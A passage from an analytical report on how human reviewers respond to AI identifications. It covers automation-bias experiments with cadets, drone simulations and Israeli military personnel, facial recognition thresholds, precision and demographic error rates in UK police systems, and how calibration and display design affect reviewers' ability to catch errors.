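On that reading, the 45% is not a rate of under-reliance, and the study doesn't show whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common. The 8% and 18% would also understate over-reliance, because they would include people who had no right answer to give up. Excluding them would probably still leave a gap between cadets and the public. Cadets got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the public, so they presumably started with a right answer more often and had more chances to be misled.

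The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Kahn and colleagues think military training and courses on AI may have helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. The cadets also earned a small amount of course credit for completing the survey. They were more sceptical of AI to begin with, as more of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way.

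Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to how often either group switched. The cadets may therefore be harder to sway in general, rather than especially resistant to software. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The young public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible outside the experiment if the description was honest, but it did not help the cadets here, because the researchers had decided at random which advice was right, and the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

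### A robot that was guessing

People deferred to advice far more often in a task where they could not check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put participants in charge of a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its advice, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

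The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not know this, but it had introduced itself as fallible and told them the decisions were theirs. The researchers had also reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | First experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
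| Identification was right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, when the robot disagreed with participants, their final answers were right less often than chance. The robot's form made little difference. Participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box.

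People who deferred to the robot had started out less confident in their own answer (about 49%) than those who kept theirs (about 66%). They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 points to 2.9 on a five-point scale in the second experiment. If that had been true, an unsure person would have been right to defer. Their mistake was to think the robot competent. They had little reason to think so, and they had no chance to learn otherwise because nobody told them how their earlier decisions had turned out.

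When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time and became roughly 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random. At an approval gate, a reviewer who has made the same mistake as the software will therefore become more confident in the wrong answer, and counting how often reviewers change their answers will not detect the error.

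Holbrook and colleagues say they designed the task to present a serious decision under uncertainty, not to imitate military target identification. Their percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often a trained analyst would defer to the adviser, but they show that grave stakes and a warning that it is fallible are not enough to stop people from deferring to it.

### Approving a strike

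Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal scholars seldom have evidence for their common assumption that commanders will approve almost anything targeting software recommends. He says these scholars also overlook research in which people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, tested the assumption with the political scientist Michael Gross and with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech.

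*Black Box Warfare* (2026) appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real decision support system used for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer to AI-generated intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for its errors.

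Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information about the target removed this difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence so far against the belief that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But the researchers measured willingness to strike, so the result does not show that soldiers would catch a wrong target. The approval rate falls whether an officer hesitates over a correct identification or a mistaken one. "Aversion" may not be the right word either, because an approval rate does not show whether the software's advice was better than the participants' own judgement. When many civilians may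 die, the law of war may require a commander to be extra cautious about a machine's output.

The comparison with human officers also leaves open how often participants approved strikes. Suppose, to invent some figures, that they approved 90% of the strikes based on human intelligence and 80% of those based on the software. They would be averse to the algorithm by comparison, but they would still approve most of its proposals, which is what worries critics of rubber-stamping.

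### A detection aid that hints at identity

Software can influence an identification without proposing one. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) asked 28 soldiers to find human figures in an immersive virtual environment, by day and by night, and to say whether each was hostile or friendly. In some conditions, an automatic aid highlighted figures it had detected. It did not label them as hostile or friendly, but the researchers biased one version towards detecting hostile figures and another towards detecting friendly ones.

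The aid helped the soldiers find people, especially at night. They were also better at telling friend from enemy among the highlighted figures than among the rest. But the amount of evidence they needed before calling a figure hostile shifted with the aid's bias, though only for highlighted figures.

This response is reasonable if the aid picks out enemies more readily than friends, because a highlight is then some evidence that the person is an enemy. But it endangers any friendly soldier or civilian the aid highlights, since the person looking at them is now slightly readier to see an enemy. A procedure that asks a human to approve identifications, but treats detection as a technical preliminary, would not take this influence into account. The study had 28 participants, too few to estimate how large the effect would be across an army, but unlike most of the other studies it tested soldiers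 as they searched a scene, rather than through a questionnaire.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their percentages cannot isolate the effect of any single cause.

| Study | Participants | Was the advice right? | What the researchers counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Varied at random | Any switch | A human analyst |
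| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | Varied at random | Switches to a wrong answer | A human analyst and the public |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 adults in two experiments | Varied at random | Reversals and loss of accuracy | Other robots |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Not part of the reported result | Willingness to approve a strike | Human intelligence officers |
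| Reiner and colleagues | 28 soldiers | Biased towards one side in some conditions | Detection and identification | No aid |

The most plausible explanation for the gap between the cadets' 8% and the robot experiments' 58% or more is that the cadets could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, they had a guide to the wing and tail shapes. In the robot experiments, people had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Part of the gap comes from how the answers were counted, since the 58% includes changes of answer that corrected a mistake and excludes trials in which the robot agreed with the person, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

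Real identifications also vary in how well the reviewer can check them. A face examiner has both photographs on the screen. An analyst who has to approve the claim that a warehouse holds ammunition is often in a position more like that of the drone participants. If over-reliance depends on whether people can check the advice, it should be worst for identifications that depend on something the reviewer cannot see. Strikes usually depend on identifications of this kind.

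Time pressure explains less than one might expect. Participants in the aircraft task had 10 or 7 seconds, while those in the drone task had no time limit once the picture had reappeared, yet the drone participants gave way to the advice more often. The extra time was of little use to them because they had nothing more to look at. The aircraft surveys also cannot isolate the effect of time, because the harder rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft.

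People also follow wrong advice from each other. In the cadet study, a human analyst was about as persuasive as an algorithm, and in the Israeli study, human officers were more persuasive. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so their results cannot show that people trust a robot more than they trust a human adviser. If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing the software with a human analyst would not solve the problem, and a second reviewer who hears the first one's opinion may go along with it.

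The effect of the stakes is disputed. Shereshevsky expects high stakes to make people wary of machines, and his participants were warier when more civilians were at risk. The drone participants gave way to the robot even with dead children in mind. But they were more reluctant to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so in both experiments the prospect of killing civilians made people more cautious about shooting. It is less certain that people became more critical of the identification itself, since a reviewer can refuse a strike out of caution without noticing that the building is the wrong one.

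Survey participants also don't have to answer for a death. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre sets out the pessimists' view that soldiers who can blame their technology for mistakes have less reason to be careful. Pessimists also fear "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. Deskilling would take months or years to develop, so the cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, could not show it happening. Optimists hope the tools will prevent some of the errors soldiers make when they are short of information and time. The Australian Army has supported simulation research on this question. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, examines how software that interprets images affects soldiers' ethical choices, which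 is a different outcome from accuracy or willingness to strike.

The debate over automation bias and algorithm aversion is therefore partly about which experiment to generalise from. Both tendencies are real, and the same person can show both on the same day, as David does in the invented table. Kahn and colleagues point out that a lack of automation bias does not imply aversion, and a measure that reduces one need not reduce the other. The two errors also harm different people, which matters when designing an approval gate. Over-reliance harms the person the software wrongly identified, while under-reliance lets a correctly identified suspect go or leaves a real threat in place. An organisation that hears mostly about the second error will be tempted to train its reviewers to agree with the software.

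### When the software is nearly always right

A reliable aid may make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), a review of earlier experiments by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, is the usual source for this claim. Kahn and colleagues quote it as saying that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. In a well-known early experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), people performed several flight tasks on a computer while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People whose system stayed at one level of reliability, whether high or low, noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system alternated between the two.

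Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, which goes a little further than the finding they quote. An aid that is always highly accurate differs from a variable one in both its average accuracy and its steadiness, and the steadiness may explain much of the difference in automation bias. People whose aid has bad spells get regular reminders to check it, which people with a steady aid don't get.

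Nor does the finding mean that a less accurate system would be safer. Suppose that one system makes 10,000 proposals of which 1% are wrong, and that reviewers catch only 30% of the errors. They approve 70 wrong identifications. A second system is wrong 10% of the time, which keeps its reviewers alert enough to catch 80%, and they approve 200. The first arrangement does less harm overall, although each wrongly identified person is much less likely to be saved by the reviewer. (All these figures are invented, and with a steeper fall in the catch rate or a smaller gain in accuracy the comparison could come out the other way.)

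Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors after an organisation improves its software. If they caught 80% of an early version's mistakes, some of that vigilance may have come from seeing it fail often. If so, the better software will reduce uncaught errors by less than the old catch rate would predict.

The paradox also casts some doubt on the experiments in this section. In the aircraft and drone tasks, the adviser was wrong about half of the time. Participants had little chance to discover this because they got no feedback once the advice began. But unlike an operator whose system has been right 200 times in a row, they also had no long run of good advice that could make them complacent.

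### What carries over to serving operators

Of these experiments, *Black Box Warfare* is the most likely to apply to people who might approve a real strike, because its participants were military personnel and the screen resembled one in actual use. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that such people do not automatically prefer a machine's target intelligence to a human officer's. The participants all came from one country's forces, and personnel in other forces may differ in what they trust.

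The experiment with 28 soldiers tested a different part of the job, using a highlighting aid to search a scene for people. Its result probably applies better to drone operators and vehicle crews than to staff who assemble target folders over several days.

The West Point cadets had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, with other branches of the forces and with officers in the middle or late stages of their careers. Experience could make people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. An intelligence analyst with fifteen years in the job has more knowledge to check the software against, but may also have seen it be right thousands of times. The cadets' result is a reason to doubt that rates from the general public apply to the military. However, 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often a targeting officer approves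 a wrong proposal, because the cadets' task was simpler, it is uncertain what the 8% is a percentage of, and the cadets gave their own answer first.

The results from the general public and from the drone simulation carry over only as evidence about why people follow wrong advice. People deferred more when they were unsure of their own answer, thought the adviser more capable than themselves, or had done badly in practice. There is no obvious reason why uniformed personnel would be free of these tendencies, though training might well weaken them. None of these experiments involved police officers or border guards. The closer evidence for those groups comes from face-matching experiments, which use a different task.

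Experiments on individuals are also limited in what they can show. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows that instruction will approve wrong targets without being biased, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

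None of these studies tested experienced operators who see the software's proposal before forming a view and work full shifts in which nearly every proposal is right, without knowing which few are wrong. That combination would most closely resemble an approval gate.

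## Setting the threshold and showing how sure the system is

An organisation can largely decide how many wrong proposals reach its reviewers by choosing the threshold. With a higher threshold, the software flags fewer wrong people but misses the right person more often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautions in its fingerprint evaluations that a single figure such as the hit rate cannot represent accuracy, because each threshold gives a different balance between these two errors.

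British police search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. Testers for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph among about 180,000 on file, and 3,914 for people without one.

| Threshold | Misses the person, if on file | Returns a false candidate, if the person is not on file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
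| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more of every 100 people who are on file. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds fewer than one more in every 100, but the share of searches that return a false candidate for someone who is not on file rises from under 3% to almost a third.

### When almost nobody in the crowd is wanted

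Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a hit rate of 90%, so it raises alerts for 18 of the 20. Its false alert rate is 1 in 10,000, so it also raises about 10 alerts for the other 99,980 people. Of the 28 alerts, 18 are right, which is a precision of 64%. If the false alert rate is 1 in 1,000 instead, there are about 100 wrong alerts and precision falls to 15%.

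Now add a reviewer who rejects half of the false alerts and also, by mistake, 5% of the true ones.

| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert rate of 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| The same, after review | 17.1 | 5 | 77% |
| False alert rate of 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| The same, after review | 17.1 | 50 | 25% |

With the same catch rate, the reviewer approves five wrong alerts in one case and 50 in the other. The reviewer also rejects a correct alert for about one wanted person in this crowd, and cannot find the two the camera missed.

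Arguments about accuracy often depend on which of these figures people quote. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that academics who observed six early trials by London's Metropolitan Police found only eight of 42 matches correct. The force rejected the findings and told the press that its system made an error in about one case in 1,000. Both figures can be true, because the academics counted errors as a share of matches and the police counted them as a share of faces scanned.

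The College of Policing's guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. If a force only just met that limit in the crowd above, about five of every six alerts would be wrong. The limit protects the average passer-by from being stopped, but an officer who receives an alert cannot use it to judge how likely the alert is to be right.

Shortening the watchlist lowers the false alert rate roughly in proportion, because the software compares each passer-by with fewer faces. But if the police cut the list to a tenth of its length at random, only a tenth as many people on it will walk past, and precision will stay about the same. Precision improves if they instead remove the people who are least likely to be in the area.

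### How Essex Police chose a setting

Essex Police had two studies to draw on when it had to choose a threshold. One was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Its testers used 2022 video of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. They ran the video against a watchlist of 180,000 and scaled the false alert rates down to more realistic list sizes. The first three columns below give their results for a list of 18,000, and the last three apply those results to the invented crowd of 100,000 with 20 wanted people.

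| Threshold | Hit rate | False alert rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 120 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 5 | 78% |

According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised the force not to set the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55 because the system might then miss dangerous offenders. He thought lowering it to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile, since this would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alarms. The force chose 55.

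His conclusion about 51 is sound, and the case for it is stronger than it looks from the two percentages, because the first is a share of the wanted people who walk past and the second is a share of everybody else. In the crowd of 100,000, a gain of 1.7% is about a third of one wanted person. The 0.23% appears to refer to the test's list of 180,000, so with a list of 18,000 it would mean about 23 more people wrongly flagged. The advice against going higher is more debatable. Moving from 55 to 60 would mean missing about half a wanted person more in this crowd and wrongly flagging about 12 fewer people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the people on the list are and what happens to people flagged by mistake, so a technical adviser cannot settle it alone.

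The force had earlier stated that it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above". According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that this figure came from tests of software made by another company, NEC. A threshold is meaningful only for the product on which it was measured. The test of Cognitec's software covered settings from 0.7 to 0.9, and the test of Corsight's covered settings from 35 to 70. In the National Physical Laboratory (2025) test of IDEMIA's software, the settings run into the thousands.

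### Why a search with no threshold always finds somebody

A live system needs a threshold because every passer-by would otherwise set off an alert, but a database search can work without one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls a search with the threshold set to zero an investigation and a search with a higher threshold an identification.

With the threshold at zero, the software only ranks the photographs, so someone comes first even if the right person is not on file. Cognitec's testers took the top 200 for each search, so a search for someone not on file could return up to 200 candidates, all of them wrong.

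Accuracy figures for facial recognition searches usually leave out searches for people who are not in the database. Cognitec's software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%, but all of those people were on file. Suppose that detectives run 1,000 searches and only 600 of the people they are looking for have a photograph in the database. At the tested accuracy, software that always returns a candidate would put the right person first in about 599 searches, or 60%, and the wrong person first in about 401. Better software could hardly improve on this unless the police also let it return no candidate.

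A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, which makes the wrong candidates more convincing. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, more than 100 times as many as in the test, and that about 25,000 searches are run each month. It also reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is on file. In the test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached 99%. This suggests police use thresholds in the range where false candidates are common, and depend on the reviewer to remove them.

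### Current error rates, and why the street is harder

Under good conditions, the best face recognition software now makes very few errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives NIST's results for searching 1.6 million custody photographs using another custody photograph. The best system in early 2025 missed the right person in about one in 2,000 searches, at a threshold that produced a false match in about one in 300. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with 12 million people on file, and had cut its errors in matching border photographs with visa photographs by more than 40% since 2025. This is the company's own account, and a buyer cannot work out from a rank and a percentage cut how many errors remain.

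These rates get much worse with poorer photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system for custody photographs misses about one person in 30 when it matches pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs, an 18-fold increase. A shop's security camera is a harder setting than a kiosk, and nobody has a large collection of such images with known identities to test on. Cognitec's 99.9% likewise comes from sharp pictures with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

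The two studies in Essex show that a system can perform much worse on the street than in a favourable test. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, Corsight's software found 89% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. When University of Cambridge researchers sent actors past the force's own cameras, the system found 50.7% at the same threshold. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that there were 188 actors.

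Several features of the laboratory's test made the task easier. The organisers photographed the volunteers to custody standard on the day of the walk, whereas the police may have only an old picture of a wanted person. They also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. All five filming days were sunny, yet the daily hit rate still varied from 84% to 93%. It is unclear how much of the gap these features explain, because the Cambridge test also used volunteers. Essex Police should probably plan on the lower figure, because it comes from the force's own cameras, and expect that about half of the wanted people who walk past will never come to an officer's attention.

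False alerts are rare in both studies, but the laboratory's rate of 1 in 5,700 is based on very few of them. At threshold 55, three people set off seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, because the software wrongly matched her on about half of her ten walks. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may therefore set off alerts repeatedly, while most people never do.

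Police results in the field cannot replace such tests. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests since the force resumed live facial recognition. The laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 1,800 would predict about six false alerts, so zero is encouraging, though it depends on how the force classified the 30 alerts that officers did not act on. The force also cannot count the wanted people the cameras missed, which is why researchers send actors whose identities they know past the cameras.

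A test result also applies only to the version tested. The Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the outlet that later versions were more accurate and much less biased.

### Differences between groups

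Face recognition misses people at fairly similar rates across demographic groups, but it matches people in some groups to the wrong person far more often than others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ten best systems in NIST's tests produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top system in March 2025 had a false match rate of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65.

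The size of these ratios is open to dispute. Dividing one small and uncertain rate by another gives a very uncertain result, and a few photographs filed under the wrong name can inflate a country's false matches. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the federation that in practice the difference between racial groups was a factor of about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he also sees how customers use the software. Policing Insight describes the leading systems' false positive rates as slightly higher for non-white faces but below 0.5% for all. A rate just under 0.5% may be good enough for unlocking phones, but if it applied to each passer-by, a crowd of 100,000 could produce almost 500 false alerts.

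Error rates in the British tests depended heavily on the threshold. When the testers set Cognitec's software to 0.80 and searched for Black women who were not on file, 9.9% of searches returned a false candidate, compared with 0.4% for Black men and none for white men. At 0.70, the figures were 72% for Black women and 8% for white men. At 0.90, there were no false candidates, but the software found only 87% of the Black people who were on file, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. The stricter setting therefore removed the inequality in false matches but exposed a smaller one in missed matches. A false match harms someone whose photograph happens to be on file, while a missed match may let a suspect escape.

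The Home Office answers that a trained user and an investigating officer both look at every potential match. The laboratory's test did not include these reviewers, so it does not show how many false candidates they reject. Even a high rejection rate would not remove the inequality unless it was higher for the groups with more false candidates. If reviewers rejected half of the false candidates in every group, Black women would still face more than 20 times as many as Black men at the 0.80 setting.

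The Home Office had some warning of the problem in 2022, when it tested the software after an upgrade. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the test found seven times as many correct matches as before but also more false positives for women than for men. Police ran more than half a million searches on the database between 2018 and 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier. The Home Office has since bought software from IDEMIA to replace Cognitec's. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new software has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant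 demographic variation, but police will still have to use those settings.

Live recognition shows a similar pattern. In an earlier test of the NEC software used in London, false positives rose and became uneven between groups at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. With Corsight's software, differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55. The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55, but noted that seven false alerts were too few to reveal a difference between groups. The test therefore detected no unequal treatment at that setting, but did not show that there is none.

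The Cambridge researchers found another kind of inequality: the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly. This makes no difference to people who are not on the watchlist. But if two equally wanted men walk past, one Black and one white, the police are more likely to stop the Black man. A reviewer will not notice this disparity by checking whether each match is correct.

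### Published figures for military systems

Much less public information is available about the accuracy of military object recognition. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The Pentagon has changed the software many times since, so these figures cannot show how well Maven works today. It does not appear to have published newer, comparable figures. The number of targets struck with Maven's help in Iran does not show how many of them the software and its users had identified correctly.

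Better algorithms may well have raised the 60%. Drops in accuracy like the one in snow are more likely to persist, since any system can meet weather, camouflage or camera angles that its developers did not include in training. An officer who has to approve a target needs to know how often the software is right in conditions like those in the image, which an overall average does not show.

### Why a score is not a probability

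Some products present the similarity score as a percentage, which makes it look like the chance that the match is right. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default "confidence threshold" of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in custody photographs. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for policing. A threshold of 80% or 99% does not mean that the same percentage of matches will be correct.

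Turning a score into a probability also requires knowing how likely a match was beforehand. The odds that an alert is right equal the odds that the passer-by was on the watchlist, multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false alert rate. In the first example, the starting odds are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. The hit rate divided by the false alert rate is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, so the odds that an alert is right are 1.8 to 1, which is the 64% found earlier. If the police move the camera to a street where only two of every 100,000 people are on the watchlist, the odds fall to 0.18 to 1, or 15%, even with the same software and threshold.

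A vendor therefore cannot put the right probability on an alert without knowing who is likely to be in the crowd. The same applies to a database search, where the probability depends on how likely the person is to be on file and on any other evidence (covered in a later section).

Even a very high score does not prove that two photographs show the same person. Grother attributes high scores between supposedly different people to twins, siblings and records that list one person under two names. In the British tests, a pair of identical twins scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person normally do. Raising the threshold does not solve this problem, and a reviewer comparing the same two faces may not solve it either.

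### Calibration

To check whether a system is well calibrated, testers group its proposals by confidence level and count how many in each group were correct. Of the proposals given 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. The results go in a reliability table. The invented example below is for software that identifies vehicles in aerial images, with 100 proposals at each level.

| Stated confidence | Right in summer tests | Right in winter use |
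|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94 | 70 |
| 80% | 81 | 52 |
| 60% | 58 | 33 |

In summer, the software's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by little more than one percentage point on average. In winter, this average gap, which researchers call the expected calibration error, is about 27 points. The software still reports 95% because it learned from summer images how image features relate to accuracy, and it has no way to detect that this relation is different in winter.

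Experiments on image recognition show the same weakness. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were overconfident, but that a simple adjustment fitted on held-out test images largely corrected this. When Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) blurred and distorted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, calibration got worse as the distortion grew, even for networks that had received the adjustment.

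In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described to Defense One an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images from one sensor, taken at an oblique angle. When it received images from another sensor looking almost straight down, it was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong". A reviewer who relied on the reported confidence would have had little reason to question these results, even though most were wrong.

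A well-calibrated score can also be useless. Software that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every proposal is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the reviewer find the 30% that are wrong. To be useful at an approval gate, scores need to be visibly lower for wrong proposals than for right ones.

### What to show the reviewer

A display helps only if people who see it reject more wrong proposals. Most of the experiments tested members of the public on everyday tasks, and many measured agreement with the software or overall accuracy instead of the catch rate.

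Showing users how confident the system is has had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict from census details whether someone earned more than a certain income. Those who saw the software's confidence followed it more when it was high and less when it was low. But their final answers were no more accurate, because they had little knowledge of their own to use when they doubted the software. Seeing confidence did help pilots in a flight simulator. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, gave them an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw its changing confidence stalled less often and were more likely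 to reverse a wrong first response. They had expertise and could watch how the aircraft behaved, so they could check the aid's advice when its confidence was low.

Verbal bands such as "likely" avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that readers took such terms to be less extreme than the writers intended, and that printing the numerical range beside the word helped. These studies tested understanding, not whether anyone rejected more errors. A verbal caution can also disappear when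 somebody rewrites a report, as happened in the case of a Chinese ship described in a later section.

Ranked alternatives remind the reviewer that the first proposal may be wrong. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared lists of a fixed length with lists that grew longer when the software was less sure. Both kinds included the right answer equally often, but people chose more accurately with the lists of varying length. The method guarantees how often the right answer is on the list, but only while new cases resemble those used to set it up. A face search would also need a "none of these" option, since the right person may not be on file. Without one, reviewers could pick the best of several wrong answers and feel that they had been careful.

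Having the AI explain its answers is the most popular remedy, and it has the most worrying results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. People who saw explanations as well as the AI's answer and confidence were more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people a model that predicted flat prices. Those who could see its workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual flats, possibly because they had more information to take in.

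Explanations can help when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the pattern in the aircraft and drone experiments, where people deferred to the advice most when they could not check it. If ammunition is stored under a roof, highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the software does not help an analyst verify that the building is an ammunition store. A dated photograph of crates going into the building would give the analyst something to check.

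The Israeli targeting experiment leaves this question open for the military. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanatory features made participants less averse to the software's recommendations and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of them. But the experiment measured willingness to strike, so it would also have shown lower aversion if the explanations had made wrong targets more persuasive.

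An organisation can also show no score at all. The reviewer then cannot defer to a high number, but loses a useful warning when the number is low. A compromise is to show the software's answer only after the reviewer has made a judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two related ones: one made people wait for the AI's answer, and the other made them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations than they did when the AI gave explanations. People liked the three designs less, and the designs take more time to use. An organisation that chooses the software its reviewers like best may therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

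## Comparing a proposed face match

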